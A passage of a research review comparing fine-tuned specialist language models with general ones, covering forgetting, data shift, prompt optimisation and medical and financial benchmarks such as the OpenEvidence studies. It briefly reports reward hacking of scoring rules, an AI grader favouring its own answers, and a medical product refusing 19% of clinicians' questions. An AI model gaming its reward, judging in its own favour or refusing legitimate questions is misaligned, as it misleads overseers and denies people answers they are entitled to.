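Fine-tuning greatly improved performance on the trained tasks, but general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points across 11 measures, or 23.7 points without the two nutrition measures. The losses were often absurd. For example, a nutrition model replied to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate.

An organisation can easily miss this damage because it will test a specialist on the task it was tuned for. The losses start to matter when a request needs both the ability that tuning improved and one that it weakened. On maths problems that also set rules for the answer, such as using only lowercase letters, tuning raised the share of correct solutions from 40.6% to 65.0% but cut the score for obeying the rules from 50.1% to 21.3%.

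*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) found much less forgetting. It tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks, and counted lost and gained answers separately. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right before training and 700 afterwards, its average has fallen by ten points, but it may have lost 150 answers and gained 50. Some changes are also due to luck. If the model guesses whenever it does not know, about 67 of its original 800 correct answers were lucky. It gets 30% of questions wrong after training, so about 20 of those lucky answers would turn wrong by chance. The corrected loss is about 130 answers, or 13% of all questions.

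By this measure, continued pretraining on code or maths caused low to moderate forgetting, and larger models forgot less. Training pretrained models to reason brought large gains in maths and logic and caused little forgetting overall, though losses were larger in culture and general knowledge.

The two studies' results probably differ because they measured different things. Harmon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, mostly about knowledge and reasoning, and took care to elicit answers in the right format. Many of Tang and colleagues' tests depend on following instructions or answering in the right language. When Harmon and colleagues read the models' errors, they too found weaker instruction-following. For example, a coding model asked who the US president was might add code to its reply. They point out that a model that answers wrongly after training may still have the knowledge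 and may only have become harder to prompt.

Damaged instruction-following may also explain the poor results of specialists in plant science. *SeedBench* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 2,264 questions about rice breeding, from looking up what a gene does to recommending where to plant a variety. The best general models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4, scored 63.3 and 62.1 out of 100. Of the three agricultural specialists, Aksara scored 35.0, and two versions of PLLaMa scored 16.5 and 17.6, both lower than every general model. General models of similar size scored from 27 to 54.

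Ying and colleagues suggest that training on field-specific data damaged the specialists' ability to converse and follow instructions. They found that when a prompt included a worked example, the PLLaMa models often tried to answer the example. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the study did not compare each specialist with the model it was built from, which may have been weak already. Much of the scoring also rewards word-for-word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer phrased differently would lose points. GPT-4 wrote most of the questions, which may have favoured it.

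According to research reviewed in *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), fine-tuning on instructions usually causes more forgetting than continued pretraining, and longer training makes it worse. Developers have several ways to limit forgetting. LoRA, which freezes the original weights, usually preserves more of a model's other abilities but teaches the target task less well. *HyperRepair* (2026) lists smaller training steps, mixing old examples into the new data, and distillation among the known remedies. It proposes adding a small network, which developers can switch off, beside the tuned weights to restore general abilities. Averaging the weights of the old and new models is a popular fix, but Harmon and colleagues found it unreliable.

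No training method guarantees a safe result, so *Industrial-Instruction* recommends measuring general ability before and after tuning. It used MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that such an exam could miss the worst damage, so a company should also test the model on irrelevant inputs, other languages and unusual formatting requests.

Another option is to keep both the tuned model and its parent. In Tang and colleagues' method, the tuned model answers first, and the parent then reads the question and that answer before writing the final reply. This preserved 92.0% of the gains from tuning on average and recovered 94.2% of the general ability lost in tuning, but it requires a second model call for every request.

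The method also works with a stronger general model in place of the parent. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average error of 17.4 on the English nutrition task. When it was given the answers of a tuned 4-billion-parameter model, its error fell to 14.1, lower than that of either model alone. Training had halved the small models' average error to 16.4, only slightly better than the untuned Gemini model. Tuning therefore did little more than bring the small models level with a general one, but the small model's answers still contained information that Gemini could use.

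### When the data change

A specialist may also fail on its own task if the inputs change after training. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) studied this with spam and phishing emails in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned three small open models with a version of LoRA. They trained one copy of each model only on the Enron emails, about 33,700 messages from the early 2000s, many in formal corporate language. They trained another copy on a mixture of the Enron emails with an older, more varied spam collection and about 18,600 phishing emails from around 2020.

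The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged emails that were bad with the share of bad emails that the model flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Enron test, untuned | Enron test, trained on Enron | Mixed test, untuned | Mixed test, trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

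All three models improved on both tests, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the combination of model and data. Gemma gained 13 points from training on Enron and 41 from the mixture, while Llama gained 34 from Enron and 8 from the mixture. A company that tried only one model could easily misjudge whether its data were good enough.

The published tables omit the Enron-trained models' scores on the other collections, so they do not show how far accuracy falls when the style of email changes. The evidence for what goes wrong comes from individual errors. Bobe and colleagues estimated how much each word pushed the best model, Gemma trained on a mixture of Enron and the other two collections, towards its verdict. They found that it treated a formal, professional style as a sign that an email was legitimate. In one newsletter labelled as spam, phrases such as "Industry News" outweighed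 "FREE". They blame the narrow style of the Enron emails, but adding the more varied data from the other collections did not remove the shortcut. Phishers could exploit it by writing in a formal style.

Errors in the labels make these scores less certain. The same Gemma model confidently predicted a different label for 18% of the 54,743 emails the team audited. No person checked all of these disagreements, and some must be the model's errors, but the team did find obvious scams labeled "legitimate".

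Bobe and colleagues trained more copies of the models to name warning signs, such as threats or odd web addresses, before giving a verdict, but this did not reliably help. Gemma's score on the mixed test fell from 0.91 to 0.70 and Mistral's from 0.84 to 0.76, while Llama's rose from 0.66 to 0.73.

### Documents and tools in place of training

If a specialist's advantage is that it remembers more facts, a general model may be able to match it by reading them. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested this with Google's Gemma 27B and its medical version, MedGemma. The models wrote conclusions for 81 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, either from memory, given only the title, or with summaries of the earlier studies. Three general models graded the conclusions from 0 to 5, and their grades agreed well with human annotators' grades on a sample.

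| What the model could read | Gemma | MedGemma | MedGemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the title | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Five search results per query | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Ten search results per query | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |
| All the correct summaries | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |

MedGemma was clearly better than Gemma when both answered from memory (p = 0.004). When both had the right documents, MedGemma's lead shrank to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.054). The documents raised Gemma's score by 0.81, twice the gain from medical training when the models answered from memory.

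MedGemma's lead may not have disappeared entirely, since a p-value of 0.054 is only just above the usual cut-off. The model also kept most of its advantage with five search results per query, which is closer to what a hospital would have than a perfect set of documents. Medical training may therefore help more when the search engine is poor, but it did not protect against bad evidence. When the researchers reversed the claims in the summaries, every model they tested wrote a false conclusion, and Gemma and MedGemma both scored about 1.

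Narrowing the setting in which a general model works can also help. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, built General AgentBench from seven existing benchmarks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and tested ten models in two settings. In the field-specific setting, a model had only the tools designed for its task. In the general setting, it had the tools from every benchmark at once and had to work out which ones it needed.

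Most models scored 10 to 30% lower in the general setting. GPT-5's average fell from 60.9 to 47.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 44.3 to 30.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.4 to 45.0. In other words, GPT-5 scored 29% higher when given only the relevant tools, with no retraining. A specialist product can get this benefit because its developers know what its users will ask for.

A narrow setting can also leave out useful tools. Several models did better at search in the general setting because they found tools that its designers had meant for other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose from 16.2 in the narrow setting to 23.1 in the general one.

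### Reinforcement learning against prompt optimisation

A company that can score a model's answers automatically can use the scores to adjust the model's weights through reinforcement learning, or to optimise its prompt with software that searches for better instructions.

GEPA is a prominent method for optimising prompts. The model attempts a few tasks, then a language model reads the attempts and feedback and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on a small batch, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on a separate validation set. The next round starts from prompts in the pool that did best on at least one example, so GEPA can build on an approach that works only on unusual cases. When the budget runs out, GEPA keeps the prompt with the best average validation score.

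Agrawal (2026) reports in *GEPA* that the prompt-optimisation method of the same name beat GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, by an average of six percentage points across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. In an earlier version of the paper, *GEPA* (2025), the method scored 38.6% on IFBench, a test of following instructions, after 678 attempts, while GRPO scored 35.9% after 24,000. Reinforcement learning did better on AIME, a set of competition maths problems. Optimising a prompt may work best where a model already has the skill and needs clearer directions, though one exception in six tasks is weak evidence for that.

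Maths scores can still improve through prompting. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) used GEPA with a DeepSeek reasoning model on 250 maths problems. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%, or 14 more correct answers, and the average response time fell by 30%. A prompt improved by hand gained only two points, which could have been chance. The test covers one optimisation run, and another might find a better or worse prompt.

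*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) allowed far fewer attempts for prompt optimisation with GEPA than for reinforcement learning, on the same narrow tasks and with the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. GEPA could score up to 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning used between about 20,000 and 160,000, with up to 2,560 training examples on one task and 10,000 on the other two, and four or eight attempts at each example. An optimised prompt is also readable, so a person may be able to see any trick it uses to cheat the scoring rule.

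*p1* (2026) notes that prompt optimisation leaves the model unchanged and often needs no access to its internals, so it can be used with closed models. But some optimised prompts fit the quirks of the examples they were developed on and do not carry over to new ones.

For some narrow tasks, reinforcement learning improves a model more than simpler training does. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a counting task using either GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and is then fine-tuned on its correct attempts. Both methods used the same problems, checker and limit on answer length. GRPO scored 10.9 points higher when the training problems were ones the model could sometimes solve, 8.4 points higher on easy problems and 9.2 on a mixture. Chaudhry tuned the settings for rejection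 sampling over 27 runs but left GRPO's at their published values, so the comparison favoured rejection sampling. GRPO may have done better because it also learns from failed attempts. The results on problems unlike those in training were inconclusive, because many answers hit the length limit.

The two approaches can also work together. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) tests a design in which GEPA updates a set of prompts after every six steps of reinforcement learning, and the model trains on each problem with every prompt in the set.

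Bridgewater's tuned model beat general models that already had the best prompts, which suggests that prompting alone can't always match tuning. This gain is more convincing than most because many other studies compare the tuned model with one that has a plain prompt, no documents or a cluttered set of tools. Part of the gain reported in those studies could have been achieved without training.

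## How have specialist and general models compared in medicine?

Medicine has the longest record of comparisons between specialist and general models, partly because licensing exams supply thousands of questions with agreed answers. Since late 2023, general models have done better in most comparisons on exam questions. The results are less settled for questions that doctors ask at work. Two studies from mid-2026 compared OpenEvidence, a popular specialist product, with the leading general models on such questions and reached opposite conclusions.

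### Med-PaLM 2 and Medprompt

At first, small models trained on biomedical text, such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT, were clearly better at medical tasks than the general models of their day. In 2023 Google applied the idea to a much larger model by fine-tuning PaLM 2 into Med-PaLM 2. Its best-known test was MedQA, whose US version has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 81.4% using a simple prompt with five examples.

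In November 2023 a Microsoft team raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its weights. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, describe their method, Medprompt, which needs a set of practice questions with known answers:

1. Before the test, GPT-4 answers each practice question and writes out its reasoning. If the answer is right, the software stores the question with the reasoning. If it is wrong, the software discards both.
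2. For each test question, the software finds the five stored questions closest to it in meaning. It does this by converting every question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. The five questions and their reasoning go into the prompt as worked examples.
3. GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

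Shuffling the options in the last step corrects for a tendency to favour certain positions in a list. Suppose GPT-4 tends to choose option C when it is uncertain. In a fixed order, that bias would favour the same answer on all five attempts. Shuffling spreads the bias across different answers, so an answer that GPT-4 favours for its content is more likely to get the most votes.

Reasoning that GPT-4 wrote itself added the most to its MedQA score, 3.4 percentage points, while worked examples and voting added 2.2 points each. These gains depend partly on the order in which the team added the parts. GPT-4 scored higher with its own reasoning in the examples (86.9%) than with reasoning that clinicians wrote for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8%).

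Medprompt's error rate was 9.8%, 27% lower than Med-PaLM 2's 13.5%. The difference is about 47 more correct answers on the whole test. Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of the questions in each of nine medical question sets until the end, to check that they had not fitted the prompt to the test. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest.

Only the practice questions in Medprompt are specific to medicine. It raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.1 points on the medical sets and 7.3 points on exams in other subjects, including law, accounting and nursing, so it probably improved how GPT-4 handles multiple-choice questions in general. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes the approach as steering a general model at run time, while it answers, rather than during training.

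The main objection to the comparison is that Med-PaLM 2 did not get the same prompting as GPT-4. Nori and colleagues copied Med-PaLM 2's scores from Google's papers. With the simple five-example prompt, GPT-4 trailed Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the nine question sets, tied on one and led by 0.1 points on the other. GPT-4's later lead came entirely from prompting, which might also have helped Med-PaLM 2.

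How much Nori and colleagues' prompting would have helped Med-PaLM 2 is uncertain, because Google had already prompted that model elaborately. Some of its answers took 44 calls to the model, and Google reported the best of several strategies for each question set, while Nori and colleagues used one strategy throughout. Google had also fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on parts of the same question sets. Because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are different models, comparing GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2 could not have shown what medical fine-tuning contributed, even with identical prompts.

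### Open models and the effect of a newer base

Open-weight models allow a more direct test. In *OpenMedLM*, Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues (2024) applied nearly the same prompting steps to Yi 34B, a general 34-billion-parameter model, and compared it with Meditron 70B, a medical model built from Meta's Llama 2 70B. They also ran the original Llama 2 70B with the same prompts as Yi. The table gives accuracy on MedQA, an Indian medical entrance exam (MedMCQA), questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) and the medical subjects of the general exam set MMLU.

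| Test | Llama 2, plain prompt | Meditron, plain prompt | Llama 2, full prompting | Meditron, its developers' best prompting | Yi, full prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 46.4% | 65.4% | 67.2% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| MedMCQA | 41.1% | 65.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| PubMedQA | 53.4% | 80.0% | 74.4% | 81.6% | 77.3% |
| MMLU, medical | 57.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 77.6% | 81.6% |

Yi beat Meditron on three of the four tests with half as many parameters. The same fairness objection applies because Maharjan and colleagues took Meditron's scores from its developers' paper. Meditron's developers also used voting, but chose the worked examples at random rather than by similarity.

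The columns for Llama 2 and Meditron are better evidence about fine-tuning, because both models started from the same weights. Medical training raised the MedQA score by 19 points with plain prompts and by 3 when both models had elaborate prompts. Across the four tests, the gap was 16 to 27 points with plain prompts and 2 to 7 with elaborate ones. Much of the plain-prompt gap probably arose because the original Llama 2 didn't answer in the expected form, which worked examples can fix. The remaining gap may slightly understate the benefit of medical training, because Meditron's prompts were simpler than Llama 2's.

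Switching the base model from Llama 2 to Yi raised scores more than medical training did on three of the tests. With full prompting, Yi beat Llama 2 by 5.4 points on MedQA, 5.1 on MedMCQA and 5.6 on the MMLU subjects. Meditron, the medically trained version of Llama 2, beat it by 3.0, 2.8 and 1.6 points on those tests. Medical training added more only on PubMedQA, where the answer depends on reading an abstract.

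### Unpublished exams and HIV cases

Any result on MedQA could reflect contamination, since the questions are public. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* (Buonocore, Russo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing 37 models on 10,963 unpublished five-option questions from Italian exams for medical school admission, licensing and residency entry.

Model size mattered most. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best overall accuracy, 91.3%, while models with up to a billion parameters averaged 12.8%, worse than guessing. On the residency questions, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got 604 of 966 right and the 405-billion version got 912. Medical training brought no visible advantage, but the comparison is uneven because nine of the ten medical models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In a fairer test on the licensing exam, Buonocore and colleagues compared an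 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three medical versions of it and again found no notable improvement.

The study tested one kind of task with the same plain prompt for every model, and its newest model dates from August 2024, more than two years ago. It is still good evidence that leaked questions do not explain why large general models do well on medical exams.

Multiple-choice exams mostly test recall. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 63 open-ended questions about HIV, from basic facts to detailed patient cases. Some cases included a misleading remark, such as that a recent patient with similar symptoms had lung cancer. GPT-4o graded each response from 0 to 5 against a reference answer. The table shows seven of the ten models.

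| Model | Type | Understanding the question | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 4.12 | 4.03 | 4.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 4.08 | 3.98 | 4.43 |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 3.96 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 3.89 | 3.68 | 4.21 |
| Meditron 3 70B | Medical | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | General | 3.63 | 3.51 | 3.94 |
| Med42 v2 70B | Medical | 3.61 | 3.45 | 3.90 |

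MedGemma beat Gemma 3, the general model of the same size and family, by 0.33 to 0.44 points, so Google's medical training clearly helped. It also came close to the best closed models. The other two medical models, Med42 and Meditron 3, scored lower than a general Llama model of the same size, though they probably started from older versions of Llama. Med42 also lost points because it didn't answer some questions. The misleading remarks lowered Meditron 3's average by only 0.04, the smallest drop among the affected models, but its scores were already lower.

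GPT-4o was a usable grader mainly because it had the reference answers. Without them, its scores rose by an average of 0.73 points, which suggests it was missing errors. Four clinicians graded nine of the answers and ranked them in much the same order as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o scored the answers' safety 1.2 points higher than the clinicians did.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

Few doctors use MedGemma or Meditron directly, but many use specialist products. The best known is OpenEvidence, a search tool that answers clinical questions with references to medical literature. It is free for verified US clinicians and carries advertising. The company estimates that 40% of US physicians use it. A rival, UpToDate Expert AI, comes with subscriptions to the clinical reference UpToDate.

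On June 12, 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of both products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers, led by Krithik Vishwanath and Eric Oermann, are mostly from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They used 500 MedQA questions, 500 items from HealthBench, and 100 questions that clinicians had typed into the hospital's private GPT service during normal work. HealthBench is OpenAI's set of health conversations, in which a grader checks each reply against criteria that physicians helped write. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, the general models did better than both products on all three tests, and GPT-5.2 had the highest HealthBench score.

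Twelve clinicians rated the answers to the 100 real questions without knowing which system had produced them. Three clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. As a baseline, the team added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. Raters could leave notes on answers, and the team sorted the notes on low-scoring answers into types of error.

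| System | Average score (1–4) | Errors in raters' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 19 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 33 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 52 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 20 |

All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the two medical products, which did no better than Google's free summary. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and its other three scores averaged about 3.37 if the overall figure is a simple mean of the four. Raters noted 52 errors in OpenEvidence's answers, including 13 for disorganisation, 15 for missing clinical content and 12 for leaving out something important to safety. The team concluded that OpenEvidence had a communication problem rather than a knowledge problem, but the 12 safety omissions only partly support this. UpToDate's main weakness was refusing to answer 19%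 of the questions. Harmful content and invented facts were rare, and the systems did not differ significantly in either.

The clinicians often scored the same answer differently, usually by a single point. Their agreement was between 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This noise has little effect on averages over 300 ratings per system, but it makes judgments about individual answers unreliable.

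### Criticisms of the study

The study's reviewers raised most of the serious objections before publication. In the first version, an OpenAI model graded answers to HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked first. One reviewer called this circular. The team replaced the single grader with a majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and added the 100 questions rated by clinicians. The reviewer replied that general models were still judging themselves and asked the team to treat the clinicians' ratings as the main evidence, which the published paper does.

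Another objection was contamination, since MedQA and HealthBench are public and models may have trained on their questions. A second reviewer said these benchmarks also partly measure how new a model is, which favours general models because their developers update them more often. The researchers answered that the 100 hospital questions had never been public, so no model could have trained on them, and that the systems fell into the same two groups on that test.

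The reviewers also objected that the team used the general models through programming interfaces but typed questions into the medical products by hand in a browser, where hidden settings might affect the answers. The team said it had no choice because the products offered no public programming interface. It declined to make all the answers the same length or format, saying that doctors see each product's own layout.

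Timing is also a problem on the two public benchmarks, MedQA and HealthBench. The researchers queried the medical products between September and November 2025 and apparently kept those answers. They queried the general models in February 2026, after replacing the versions they had first tested with newer ones. For the 100 hospital questions, they queried every system in February, so that comparison is fairer.

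The companies objected after publication. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that UpToDate criticised the study for using a small sample that outsiders cannot reproduce and for lacking a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. The researchers had published their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set. OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the study and apologise publicly. It alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing in-house product, and that the study appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's and the hospital's rules.

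Such an interest could have influenced choices such as which questions to sample. It is less likely to have influenced the ratings, because the clinicians did not know which system had written each answer, though they could still have favoured a familiar style. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that general models have an advantage in such ratings because they are more fluent and conversational. She and Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre, found the ratings of real questions the most convincing part of the study.

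### A study with the opposite result

Within weeks, the preprint *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenEvidence was better than the general models. The study took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026 and compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search on. In total, 149 physicians from 36 states made 1,156 comparisons. In each one, a physician saw a question from their own specialty and two identically formatted answers, then judged which was better on five dimensions.

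The main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, and judged the rest about equal. The win difference is 45.0 − 14.7 = 30.3 points. The table gives each system's average win difference against the other three, for physicians who saw the answers without citations.

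| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence won on every dimension, and its lead remained in several checks. Physicians tended to prefer longer answers, and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence still had a win difference of 17 points on accuracy when its own answer was shorter. Its accuracy lead fell to about 10 points when Feng and colleagues counted only answers that physicians called much better. The scores for sources and ease of checking are harder to interpret because these physicians could not see the citations. Pairs of physicians also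 agreed only weakly, especially on ease of checking.

OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the survey and paid the physicians who took part. None of the researchers works for the company. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and released the questions, answers and ratings.

The weakest point is the sample of physicians. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. Those who already liked OpenEvidence may have been more willing to respond, and account holders were almost twice as likely to do so. Physicians without an account still preferred OpenEvidence's answers on accuracy, by 22.6 points compared with 33.8 for account holders. Familiarity may explain some of the lead but probably not all of it.

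### Why the two studies disagree

The NYU study took its real questions from clinicians using a general model, while Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence users. Doctors learn what a tool is good at and choose their questions accordingly. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If many doctors do the same, each study's real questions favored the type of tool they were drawn from.

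Feng and colleagues' own data provide some evidence for this. They repeated the comparison on 187 HealthBench questions, which did not come from OpenEvidence users, and OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 to 14.1 points. The second figure is uncertain because there were so few questions (95% interval 3 to 25). OpenEvidence still led, so the source of the questions probably does not fully explain its advantage.

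The two teams also asked about different qualities. The NYU clinicians scored clarity, OpenEvidence's weakest point. Feng and colleagues left out clarity and included source quality and ease of checking, which suit a product designed around references. They also used OpenEvidence's API, because copying answers from its website can damage the formatting or cut off text. The NYU team used the website, so copying may partly explain some of the disorganised answers it recorded.

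Newer general models can't be the reason the results differ, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies. It beat OpenEvidence in one and lost to it in the other. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but there is no version number to check. Specialists may also notice errors that generalists miss. Feng and colleagues matched physicians to questions by specialty, while the NYU team did not report doing so.

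Feng and colleagues also tested AI graders by giving GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same pairs of answers the physicians had judged. The AI graders mostly agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the others, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The rank correlation with the physicians' order averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. For a panel of the models it was −0.07, or effectively no agreement. This weakens the NYU study's HealthBench result, which relied on a similar panel, but not its clinicians' ratings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), by other researchers, tests eight models for the same bias using the 620 questions and 200 simulated consultations.

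### OpenEvidence's models

In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced four models of its own. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that three are free to US clinicians. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Osler, the new default, answers in under five seconds, Sackett takes about 30 seconds and searches more, and Snow spends about five minutes on a full report for complex cases. The fourth, Darwin, is a research model for the hardest cases.

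Darwin correctly answered all 660 MedQA questions that the company used, about half as many as in the set Nori and colleagues described. Claude Fable 5 got two wrong (99.7%), Gemini 3.7 Flash five (99.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol six (99.1%). General models had risen from 81.4% to over 99% on MedQA in three years, and the test is saturated.

Harder tests leave more room for models to differ. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* gives Darwin's scores as 72.8% on MedXpertQA, 82.7% on HealthBench Professional and 87.2% on NOHARM, a test of clinical safety. OpenEvidence said Darwin beat the next-best models on all three, naming Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7.

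OpenEvidence published these results itself and gives access to Darwin only by application, which makes independent checks difficult. The scores also don't describe Osler, the model most users get by default. Stronger general models have come out since, so Darwin may no longer lead. The company acknowledged that its benchmarks test models working alone, whereas doctors use such tools to help make decisions, and it named Feng and colleagues' study as the better standard. It was less cautious in 2025, when it advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam as a first for any AI.

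Little is known about how OpenEvidence trains its models. *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, published by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, reports founder Daniel Nadler's view that smaller models trained on peer-reviewed literature beat large general ones in medicine. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*, Nadler said the company had spent six months developing its core models and training a stronger reasoning model. Neither account names a base model or specifies how much of the training was continued pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The NYU researchers wrote that they could not determine why the medical products had done worse, because their design is not public.

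### The missing test of fine-tuning

A hospital choosing between products can use the NYU study and Feng and colleagues' study directly, since it would buy the whole product. Together they suggest that a good specialist product can compete with the strongest general models on its own users' questions, but that its advantage may not carry over to other questions. A hospital could test this by having its clinicians rate answers to a sample of their own questions without knowing which system wrote each one.

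Feng and colleagues' comparison is much less useful to a developer deciding whether to fine-tune a model. OpenEvidence's answers depend on its search system, its agreements with medical journals, the layout of its replies and its model's weights. The study compared all of these at once with general models that searched the open web, so some of OpenEvidence's lead may come from better sources, as Thomson's did in legal research. Only OpenEvidence could measure what the training adds, by running its base model inside the same product.

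The best evidence about medical fine-tuning therefore comes from open models that can be compared with their base model or a closely related one. Their gains ranged from none visible on the Italian exams to a clear lead for MedGemma on the HIV questions. MedGemma's advantage shrank in Ha and colleagues' experiment once both models had the right documents. None of these experiments used a model as strong as those OpenEvidence competes with, and a stronger general model has less to learn from the same medical text.

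## How have specialist and general models compared outside medicine?

In finance, law, programming, mathematics and science, models specialised in a whole field have mostly performed worse than general models released around the same time or soon afterwards. Specialists have done better when their developers trained them on the exact task in the test or built them from a recent general model. The evidence is strongest in finance and programming and thin in law. Many of the comparisons are also unfair, usually because the specialists were smaller or older than the general models.

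### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

In March 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) explain that most of the company's applications are financial, and argue that earlier specialist models had shown that general models could not replace specialist ones. They trained the model from scratch instead of fine-tuning an existing one. They collected 363 billion tokens of financial text, added 345 billion tokens of general text to preserve broad abilities, and trained the model on 569 billion of these tokens.

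Much of the financial text was not exclusive to Bloomberg. About 82% of it came from web pages the company had selected for their financial content. Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis made up about 5 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the whole collection. A developer of general models could have gathered most of the other financial text, though perhaps not as carefully.

BloombergGPT did well against the general models of its day. On FiQA, a test of classifying financial news and posts as positive or negative, it scored 75.1%. The best of three open general models, BLOOM, scored 53.1% despite having more than three times as many parameters.

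OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared it on eight datasets with BloombergGPT and with small models tuned for single tasks, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* They took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper. The table gives GPT-4's best result on each dataset. The last two rows are accuracy and the others are F1 scores, all out of 100.

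| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Model tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news (PhraseBank) | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Sentiment of news and posts (FiQA) | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets about shares | 72.1 | – | 72.0 |
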